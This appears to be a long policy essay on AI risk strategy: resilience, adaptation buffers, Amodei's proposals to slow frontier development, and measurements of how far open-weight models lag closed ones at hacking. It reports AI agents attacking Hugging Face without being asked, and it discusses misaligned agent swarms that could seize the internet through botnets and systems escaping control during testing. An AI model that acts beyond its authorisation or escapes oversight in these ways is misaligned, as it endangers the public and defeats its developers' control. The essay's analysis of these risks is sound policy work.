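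The case for putting resilience first is weakest if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Critics think he is too confident about the limits on AI progress. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that strict speed limits apply to it at all.

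The 2025 essay partly allows for this by separating policies that would help in any future from those that would help only if AI remains a normal technology. The first group includes early warning systems, technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers. It also includes support for a free press, which the essay counts as part of a society's resilience. Releasing open models to promote competition belongs in the second group, because it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. The essay recommends pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course. A reader who expects AI to improve itself rapidly can therefore accept most of the essay's programme and reject its support for open models.

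### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the measures Thompson's view seems to call for have serious drawbacks. Thompson does not say exactly what the government should do, so in their 2026 essay they list three features of an extraordinary intervention. It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm. And it bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration. An intervention need not have all three features, but each one it has means that it needs a stronger justification.

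Suppose no company could release a model in the United States until a federal agency had tested and licensed it. The rule would be precautionary, since the agency would refuse a licence because of what people might do with the model. Kapoor and Narayanan would consider the rule extraordinary, and more so if a less restrictive measure, such as helping hospitals secure their networks, could deal with the same danger. The rule would also burden people who had done nothing wrong. If the agency refused a licence, the company would lose sales, and scientists and security staff would lose a useful tool.

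The rule would bypass normal government if the president imposed it as a licensing scheme by emergency order, but not if Congress debated and passed it as a law.

The first two marks also fit some measures that Kapoor and Narayanan support, such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders and tracking of access to dangerous materials. A government that made these compulsory would be acting before an attack and burdening innocent suppliers. Many people would accept that, because the checks would inconvenience few customers and interrupt a step that many attackers need. The number of legitimate users who lose out is probably a better guide to a restriction's worth than the number of marks it has.

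Kapoor and Narayanan worry more that the restrictions would keep growing as dangerous models become cheaper to build, and Toner shares this worry. To keep such models scarce, a government would have to license more of them and restrict open weights, and it might eventually control where AI researchers can travel and work. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such measures to say in advance where they would stop. They also expect other digital technologies with dangerous uses to follow AI, each bringing demands for similar powers, so a response to one danger could permanently expand government.

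The US government has overreached and pulled back before, as it did with its limits on encryption software in the 1990s. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. Congress narrowed the bill through the ordinary legislative process, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan's concern about bypassing that process. It also suggests that Congress could pass a narrower licensing law than they fear.

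### Who would build the defences

A government can restrict a few AI companies with a single decision, but resilience needs many public bodies to do their jobs well at the same time. Legislators have to provide money, and agencies have to cooperate, set up early warning systems and quickly get information to schools, hospitals and small businesses. In the 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US federal government is not known for doing these things well. They blame decades of giving officials and legislators more ways to block decisions and more procedures to follow before making them.

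Kapoor and Narayanan report that the government has done little so far. Supporters and critics of their view agree on several measures, including transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but by May 2026 the two had seen no concrete federal action on them. Members of Congress had written a letter urging better coordination against cyberattacks, but it contained only recommendations. Narayanan was more hopeful in *AI as Normal Technology*, an undated set of slides, where he answered the question of how prepared society was for catastrophic risks with "we have work to do but we're on track."

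The same weakness is part of why restrictions appeal to people. A president can impose them alone, for example under the Defense Production Act, which grants broad powers over private industry. Restrictions also place most of the burden on the companies that create the risk, which many people find morally satisfying. Kapoor and Narayanan understand the temptation but would rather repair the ordinary process of government, since the country will need it for every later technology.

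This is the most serious practical difficulty with their position. They assess the harms of restrictions as a real government would impose them, including the likelihood that officials would keep asking for more power. But the benefits of resilience depend on a government that works better than the one they describe. If Congress doesn't pay for hospitals to improve their security, calling a restriction brittle won't make the hospitals safer. The history of fuzzers is somewhat reassuring, because private companies did much of that work without waiting for Congress. However, a small water utility may lack the money and security engineers that a software company has.

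*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) still called resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risks. It also announced STABL, a nonprofit research organisation that will study ways to improve resilience, among other subjects.

Slow institutions also make extra time more valuable, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a short restriction can provide some. In their 2026 essay, they say that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that voluntary testing before release, if companies do it well, could give defenders longer to prepare. They consider export controls on chips a modest intervention that will not keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, and efforts such as Project Glasswing important but insufficient. They think restrictions can gain a few months at most, so they consider investment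 in resilience more urgent.

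## The case for short delays used to prepare

Kapoor and Narayanan think a few months of restricted access helps defenders only a little, but Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would base policy on that delay. In her 2025 essay, she accepts most of the case for denying access to dangerous models, but she doesn't think it follows that governments must indefinitely prevent such models from spreading. She is open to tracking chips, guarding model weights and adding safeguards, as long as nobody expects these measures to work for more than a couple of years.

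### Why permanent denial gets harder

A given AI capability is most expensive for the first developer to reach it. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. She illustrates the problem for enforcement by imagining that nuclear technology had developed the same way, so that a bomb needed less and less uranium, and less enrichment. At first, inspectors could watch the large stocks of uranium and the advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a tiny amount of uranium. Inspections would then intrude on far more people and miss more bombs.

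The comparison shows that enforcement would become harder to tolerate over time, but not how quickly. A government might reasonably accept three years of tolerable controls even if it expected them to be intolerable by the tenth. The argument therefore counts against permanent controls but does not rule out temporary ones.

Many supporters of open-source AI show that permanent denial would be oppressive and wouldn't work, and stop there. Toner replies that this does nothing about the original danger. If dangerous models will spread anyway, someone has to make attacks less damaging before that happens.

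### The adaptation buffer

An adaptation buffer is the time between when a dangerous capability is clearly forecast and when it becomes widely available. People can use this time to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. The frontier lag is the time between when a closed model first shows the capability and when an open-weight model matches that model. It is usually shorter than the adaptation buffer because it starts later.

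Writers often blur the two. Toner first describes the buffer as the gap between frontier models and models that have spread. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) likewise starts it when a model first demonstrates the capability. But Toner also says that better forecasting can lengthen the buffer, which makes sense only if the buffer can begin before the demonstration. In her example, OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. She took this as a clear forecast and concluded in 2025 that the buffer for that capability had already started.

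If no one forecasts a dangerous capability, defenders can prepare for it only during the lag between the first developer reaching it and others catching up. The public had little warning of Claude Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits, so defenders had hardly more time to prepare than other developers needed to catch up. In July 2026, AISI, which treats this lag as preparation time for defenders, estimated it at four to seven months for hacking skills.

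Toner sketches how defenders might use the time, but stresses that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Governments could teach the operators of power and water systems what attacks to expect and help them change their practices. They could also draw up plans for recovering from a major attack, and encourage companies to build the best models' new capabilities into widely used defensive software before attackers get them. She suggests defending against pathogens by screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing treatments that work against many diseases, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring.

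Much of this work doesn't involve AI. In a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Helen Toner: OpenAI Reflections, Adaptation Buffers, and AI in Warfare*, Toner complained that people discussing misuse focus too much on whether a model helps attackers or defenders more. Whether a terrorist plot succeeds may depend more on how early the FBI detects it.

### Two ways to lengthen it

A limited delay in wide availability lengthens the buffer. Toner sees value in the usual pattern, in which companies keep their newest models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. She favours nonproliferation if it means this kind of friction.

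Forecasting a dangerous capability earlier lengthens the buffer by starting it sooner. She praises AI companies for running uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task such as making a bioweapon. If a trial shows that a model is close to being useful for such a task, defenders have a reason to start work before it becomes useful.

Suppose researchers clearly forecast a capability in January, a closed model first shows it in April, and an open-weight model makes it available to everyone in November. In this invented example, the frontier lag is 7 months and the buffer is 10. If the defences take 14 months from the forecast, they will be ready the following March, leaving society exposed for 4 months.

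The exposure is the time from the forecast until the defences are ready, minus the buffer. If the buffer is longer than that time, there is no exposure. The table shows how the exposure changes when one or more of the dates move.

| What happens | Clear forecast | Wide availability | Buffer | Defences ready | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dates | January, year 1 | November, year 1 | 10 months | March, year 2 | 4 months |
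| Release comes two months later | January, year 1 | January, year 2 | 12 months | March, year 2 | 2 months |
| Forecast comes two months earlier | November, year 0 | November, year 1 | 12 months | January, year 2 | 2 months |
| Both changes | November, year 0 | January, year 2 | 14 months | January, year 2 | None |
| Original dates, but defenders wait for the April demonstration | January, year 1 | November, year 1 | 10 months | June, year 2 | 7 months |

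A two-month delay and two months' extra warning each halve the exposure, and together they eliminate it. The delay helps even if defenders ignored the forecast, provided that they finish eventually, whereas the earlier forecast helps only if someone acts on it. In the last row, defenders have the same ten-month buffer as in the first row but waste three months of it waiting for proof.

If nobody builds the defences, the delay only postpones an indefinite exposure, and the earlier forecast only gives people more warning of it. If defenders could finish in 10 months instead of 14, they would close the gap without any delay or extra warning.

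Real defences are finished at different times. A large bank, for example, may be ready months before a rural hospital. The length of the exposure is also a poor guide to how much damage happens during it. The rush of critical flaws that made Lambert nervous came more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. Fourteen months is also a more confident estimate than anyone could make today, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested.

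This uncertainty is a reason to end a delay when defences are ready instead of on a fixed date. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) judges whether the risk of an open-weight release is acceptable by how much harm the receiving society can absorb at the time, so a model too dangerous to publish this year could be acceptable next year. The framework also holds that open-weight releases can strengthen resilience in ways closed models cannot. A delay might therefore slow some of the preparation it is meant to allow.

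### "Automation isn't automatic"

A reader commenting on Toner's essay distinguished delaying proliferation from forecasting and mobilising resilience. The reader had been using the slogan "automation isn't automatic" for a similar argument. Even if defenders have a better model than attackers, somebody still has to turn it into a working tool, install it and use it. Preparing in advance makes each step faster.

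Software patches, for example, take a long time because developers have to test them for conflicts with other programs before release, and the people who run the affected computers have to test them again while keeping their services going. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* finds that in the months after Mythos Preview, the new models sped up the discovery of flaws but did not speed up repairs to match. Many systems stay unpatched for months or years, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, so an extra two months would make little difference to them.

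In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Toner said she expects a dangerous transition period even if AI helps defenders more than attackers in the long run, which she thinks may happen. She called it naive to assume that this advantage means all will be well. A disaffected teenager can start using a new model much sooner than thousands of infrastructure operators can go through their old code. The operators also need well-designed tools that someone with little knowledge of AI can use at a water treatment plant, rather than the most capable model.

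This is Ee and Kraprayoon's main reply to the idea of relying on a buffer. They agree that restricting access gains valuable time, but write that buffers "do not imply a strategy for using that time well." They cite China's experience of Covid-19 as a warning. After the first lockdowns, China stamped out the virus within its borders, and for two years people could travel freely inside the country. But Chinese vaccines were less potent than the Western mRNA vaccines, and too few vulnerable old people took them. When the government ended its "zero Covid" policy, a devastating wave of deaths followed.

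China's leaders had two years to prepare and knew which virus they faced. A longer delay or a better forecast probably would not have helped them without better vaccines and more people willing to take them.

To avoid the same mistake in cybersecurity, Ee and Kraprayoon want an equivalent of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. Officials would begin by deciding whom to help first. They could choose cloud companies and security contractors, whose improvements reach many customers at once, or services whose failure would do the most damage. Recovery time matters too, because operators might restore a well-protected power grid in hours but need days to repair a damaged water plant.

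The government would then pay people to turn models into tools for particular workplaces. National laboratories could supply digital twins (software replicas of physical control systems) so that engineers could test tools without endangering a real plant. The US health research agency ARPA-H is already spending more than $40 million on automated tools to find and fix flaws in hospital systems, and one of its teams is building digital twins of hospitals. Finally, engineers would work alongside operators to install the tools, since many hospitals, utilities and ports could not do it alone. Security companies have little reason to build products for such a small, scattered market.

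This plan aims to shorten the 14 months that the defences take, which a longer buffer would leave unchanged. It is also harder to carry out than a delay, which a company can decide on alone. The plan needs public money, several agencies and a supply of engineers, all of which Kapoor and Narayanan found hard to count on.

### Whether a short delay is worth attempting

The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that even a temporary restriction is worth the effort. After OpenAI models broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, he argued in the Berkman Klein Center's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) that control is futile and policy should turn to defence. He argued that any regulation would have to be global, which he considers impossible, and that the industry's money would weaken even national rules.

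His objection is strong against a policy that needs every capable developer to comply, but weaker against using a lag that exists anyway. The Project Glasswing partners got their head start without a treaty, because Anthropic chose to restrict its own model and its competitors needed time to match it. But the example also shows that a government may be able to add little. If most of the lag comes from the difficulty of building a comparable model, a policy of limited delay might extend it by only a few weeks, and most of the benefit would come from using the existing months better.

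Even a short delay has drawbacks. Ee and Kraprayoon note that restricting a model postpones its benefits, makes its developer's claims harder to check and divides organisations into those with access and those without. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that focusing on restrictions may divert money from defences. A delay is easier to justify when its supporters can name the work that people will finish before it ends.

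### Where the strategy may fail

Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will be fast enough. She writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if AI creates several new threats within a few years, along with economic disruption and international turmoil. Progress on that scale would shorten each buffer, and the defences would compete for the same people. Suppose, in the invented example, that a second capability follows the same dates and that defending against it requires the same security engineers, who can deal with only one threat at a time. They would finish the second set of defences 28 months after the forecast, leaving society exposed to that threat for 18 months instead of 4, so a two-month delay would make little difference.

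One reader of Toner's essay feared that attackers might be so far ahead that defenders never catch up, and pointed to security testers who have shown how easily an intruder could get into a water treatment plant at night and reach the reservoir of treated water. Someone replied, more hopefully, that if such openings have existed all along and hardly anyone has used them, the number of people who want to cause mass harm may matter more than the difficulty of doing it. This is somewhat reassuring about attacks that need little skill, but less so about engineered pathogens, where a lack of skill may be what has stopped the few people who wanted to use them.

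A model that people have already downloaded can also become more dangerous. Toner mentions that new techniques could suddenly make such models much better at hacking. There are already signs of gradual improvement. Lawfare reported in 2026 that researchers were getting better at using open-weight models to find flaws, even though these models were less capable than the latest closed ones. Aspen Digital says open-weight models are approaching parity with Anthropic's closed models when combined with harnesses (software that gives a model tools and organises its work) and other supporting systems.

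If someone published a harness that gave an old open-weight model a dangerous new skill, the skill would be widely available that same day. There might be no frontier lag, and withholding new models would not create one. Defenders could rely only on the time an earlier forecast had given them and any general protections, such as backups, already in place. Forecasters would therefore need to test what released models can do with better tools, as well as what the next frontier model can do.

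Toner's argument covers misuse but not loss of control, so it doesn't apply to the Hugging Face break-in, in which no human attacker directed the models. In her Fortune article about the break-in, *Helen Toner: the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, she wrote that AI developers had long expected such an incident and still didn't know how to prevent one. One of the two models involved was not yet cleared for public release, so part of the danger came before a buffer would have ended.

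By then the White House was in effect requiring companies to test their most advanced models before a wide release. Toner argued that this did not cover what companies do with those models internally. She proposed running the same tests on the best internal models regularly, perhaps every quarter. Later measures could include inspectors who work inside AI companies, as bank examiners do in large banks, and rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. She noted that no existing policy on frontier models would have forced OpenAI to tell even the government about the break-in.

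These measures would give outsiders earlier warning of a loss of control, but they would not delay the next system. Another reader asked, in a comment on Toner's 2025 essay, why developers shouldn't slow down if they could coordinate at all. In the invented example, slower development would delay the April demonstration as well as the November release, which matters if the system can do harm as soon as it exists.

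## The case for slowing the most advanced developers

Slowing the most advanced developers delays a new model for everyone, including the company that would have built it, while restricting a finished model only keeps it away from most people. In September 2026, supporters of a slowdown gained an unusual ally in Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

### What a slower frontier does to the lag

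Slowing the leading developer doesn't necessarily postpone the day when everyone has a capability. Suppose a leading company would reach a dangerous capability in January, and a follower would publish an open-weight model with the same capability in July. If the leader slows down and gets there in May instead, the follower's release may or may not be delayed too, depending on how the follower works.

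A follower that makes its own progress still publishes in July, so the frontier lag falls from six months to two. A follower that copies the leader, for instance by training on answers from the leader's model, has nothing to copy until May. If copying takes six months, it publishes in November.

| What happens | Leader reaches the capability | Follower publishes it | Frontier lag |
|---|---|---|---|
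| No slowdown | January | July | 6 months |
| Leader slows by 4 months, follower works independently | May | July | 2 months |
| Leader slows by 4 months, follower copies | May | November | 6 months |
| Leader slows by 8 months, follower works independently | September | July | None: the follower is first |

If the follower works independently, the slowdown hurts defenders who need the leader's model. A programme like Project Glasswing would give them a head start of two months instead of six. Defenders who started work because of an early forecast neither gain nor lose time, because the follower still releases its model in July. If the follower copies the leader, these defenders gain four months. Real followers probably mix copying with their own research, so the follower's release would slip by between zero and four months.

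A leading developer that slows down alone also can't delay the capability by more than its lead over a competitor working independently. Amodei says American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. One cautious company can therefore delay the capability by only a few months. If all the American companies slow down together, their lead over China becomes the limit.

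### Why fear of losing control favours a slowdown

A system can escape its developer's control during testing, so in this example the danger of losing control begins in January, not July. Slowing the leader by four months delays that danger by four months, whether or not the follower copies the leader.

People who think it is hopeless to keep models away from criminals can therefore still support a slowdown. Toner's objection that controls grow more intrusive as a capability gets cheaper barely applies here, because only a few companies can build the most advanced systems. The politics may be harder, since these companies are rich and their governments want them to win.

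Resilience is also likely to help less against loss of control than against misuse. A bank that improves its defences after a robbery can usually assume that the next robbers will be about as skilled. But AI systems that help build their own successors might improve quickly. If companies produced several generations in a year, hospitals could still be installing defences against one when the next arrived. General protections such as backups would still limit the damage, but they would not bring a system back under control.

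### Amodei's change of mind

In June 2026 Amodei wanted mandatory testing of powerful models and government power to block dangerous ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 12 September he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly and gave two reasons for changing his mind.

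One reason was that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The independent evaluator METR has since estimated the size of this effect at Anthropic. His other reason was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. The damage was small, but he thinks more capable agents that were equally misaligned could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Resilience would help somewhat against this particular disaster, because well-patched computers are harder to hijack.

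Amodei still thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. Models then couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, and he compares studying their safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do these things, so researchers can study the failures directly. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Most of that work would fall to researchers at a few companies, who are much easier to organise than thousands of hospitals and water utilities. It's less clear that a year or two of work would be enough to solve the problem.

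He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support.
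3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned from general steps to legislation. He wants a law with at least five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
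2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Evaluators with roughly an employee's access check that each company's safety practices are adequate and work as described.
4. A company waits, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
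5. A qualified agency blocks models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Without it, developers could put each new model to work on its successor the day the model was finished.

In September Amodei also considered limiting the computing power companies use to research new capabilities. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investor's newsletter. Parekh points out that the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train, since an agency could stop a company from creating a model at all. By Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria, this would be at least as precautionary as licensing releases. But Amodei wants legislation and a defined procedure for each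 decision, which partly answers Kapoor and Narayanan's worry about governments bypassing the normal process.

Anthropic has begun to do some of this itself. It postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. When a new model advances the frontier, the company will also wait 14 days before using it in research on future models. Constantin adds that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves the software that detects misuse, and that it is moving more than 100 additional technical staff into alignment, security and safeguards.

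OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published a similar essay on the same day. They want shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and they disclosed that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September. But Parekh notes that they proposed no waiting period, role for government or means of enforcement.

### Anthropic's stake in a slowdown

Amodei has a large commercial interest in how any slowdown works. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company listed its shares in November, and they had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before Amodei's second essay.

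Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom but notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. If all developers slowed down together, Anthropic would keep its lead. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let frontier developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf proposes entrusting Amodei with less power.

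The same interest can make a company slow down too little. Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the need to balance safety with pressure from investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the more basic objection that although Amodei hopes a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, staying in the lead also pushes its competitors to go faster.

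This makes Amodei's case for outside evaluators and an agency with legal powers more persuasive than his case for trusting Anthropic's own restraint. He may still be right about the danger, and a six-week delay is a real sacrifice for a company that is a few months ahead of its competitors.

### Whether a few months would be enough

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks Amodei's proposals are helpful but far too small. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the group's reply, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China.

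The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate a deal. If China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, the group would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to them, and look for ways to slow China down. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely.

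Lifland estimates how much time the proposed measures would gain. If the 60-to-90-day waiting period began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, which he calls a generous assumption, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version, kept up throughout the acceleration, would postpone these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates this.

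The six-week delay has a small effect because Anthropic's researchers keep working while the training run waits. The waiting period, by contrast, applies again to every new model. All these figures are medians from one group's model, with wide uncertainty. Even so, they suggest that a waiting period alone would fall well short of the year or two that Amodei says would be useful. The rest would have to come from his fifth principle, and the time gained would depend on where the agency set its thresholds.

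The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. It agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but expects constant disputes over which ones are dangerous, because the science of risk assessment is still poor. A cap would require fewer such judgements, but it would also slow safety research unless the rules exempted it.

### Critics who expect a slowdown to fail

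Many critics accept that AI is dangerous but think a slowdown would help rivals. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* criticizes two proposals more drastic than Amodei's domestic plan: an AI version of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to ban building more AI computing power in the United States. It argues that American security guarantees did more than the nuclear treaty to stop countries from building nuclear weapons. It also says it is too late for a pause, because Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites.

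The Taiwan example is good evidence that hacking tools have spread, but it is little evidence about whether companies could still postpone more powerful systems that nobody has built. The worry about rivals is harder to answer. A Chinese developer that is behind but makes progress independently would keep advancing while American companies waited, which is why Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects to Amodei's proposal. The AI Futures Project accepts much the same premise about the American lead and concludes that the United States and China need a deal.

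Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, chiefly export controls on chips. This position makes his third step harder. China's commerce ministry called his September essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The Chinese commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei wants China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. These remarks appeared in Chinese state media, which has reason to attack an American competitor, but a government that thinks a slowdown is a trick to keep it behind is unlikely to join one.

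### How governments responded

American leaders mostly rejected a slowdown. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies held accountable but also stressed the need to stay ahead.

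On 29 September President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary.

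Like Amodei's first step, the Accord calls for outside evaluators, but Basu sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei signed it and called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The vice president said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

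The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. Amodei welcomed this. But agreeing to report incidents is much easier than agreeing to slow down.

The Accord mentions possible future laws, and Congress may be more willing to pass one in 2027. Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. A federal bill would still need Trump's signature. Trump signed an order to curtail state AI laws, whereas Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to set stricter rules in most areas.

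## How long dangerous capabilities stay restricted

All four positions depend partly on how long a dangerous capability stays with the companies that develop it first. In 2026, open-weight models took roughly four to seven months to match closed ones at hacking, the dangerous capability that researchers have measured best. This delay, called the frontier lag, reflects current practice, in which the leading Western companies mostly keep their weights private and several Chinese companies publish theirs.

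### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers give an open-weight model a set of tasks, find the earlier closed model that did about equally well, and count the months between the two releases. An open model from June that performs like a closed model from February is four months behind.

The result depends on the tasks. For its July 2026 estimate, AISI gave each model 70 short tasks that test particular skills, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, while the hardest usually require more than ten years in the field. AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and involves a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20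 hours.

On the short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. The two ends of AISI's "4 to 7 months" therefore come from two kinds of test, not from a margin of error around one measurement. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in its internal tests.

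AISI gives less weight to the ranges because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or just loses track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, as a determined attacker would, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

Epoch AI instead combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, to put models on a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which has a separate version for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* places GLM-5.3 where the best closed models stood 6 to 7 months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so its closed equivalents date from January or February, before Claude Mythos Preview was publicly known. But Fasano and colleagues found a lag of less than five months when they compared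 GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview itself, since both can build complete exploits unaided.

Both can be right, because a model can cross an important threshold while its average score still trails. For someone defending a hospital, the date when an open model can first build a working attack probably matters more than the date when its average score catches up.

Old tests can make the lag look too short, because once the best models score close to the maximum, a weaker model can score nearly as high. Epoch AI found that the benchmarks people first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had this problem, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at building exploits. For the same reason, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against judging every generation of models by one fixed set of benchmarks.

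Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also give lags for skills other than hacking. The table lists them beside the hacking figures.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | What the test covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
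| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Attacks on simulated networks | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking, many tests combined | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | Overall ability, many tests combined | 4 months on average |
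| Epoch AI | Open-weight models in September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |

CAISI found a shorter lag for hacking than for overall ability, and Epoch AI found the reverse. The lag AISI measured for hacking shrank between 2025 and 2026, while the lag Epoch AI measured for overall ability grew slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four. So it isn't safe to apply a lag measured for one skill to another.

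### Kimi K3

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due to be released. CAISI (2026) reports that the model was clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the best American models.

The ExploitBench test gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The most serious result is running the attacker's own code on the target machine, which the best models managed for 20 of the 41 flaws on average and Kimi K3 for none.

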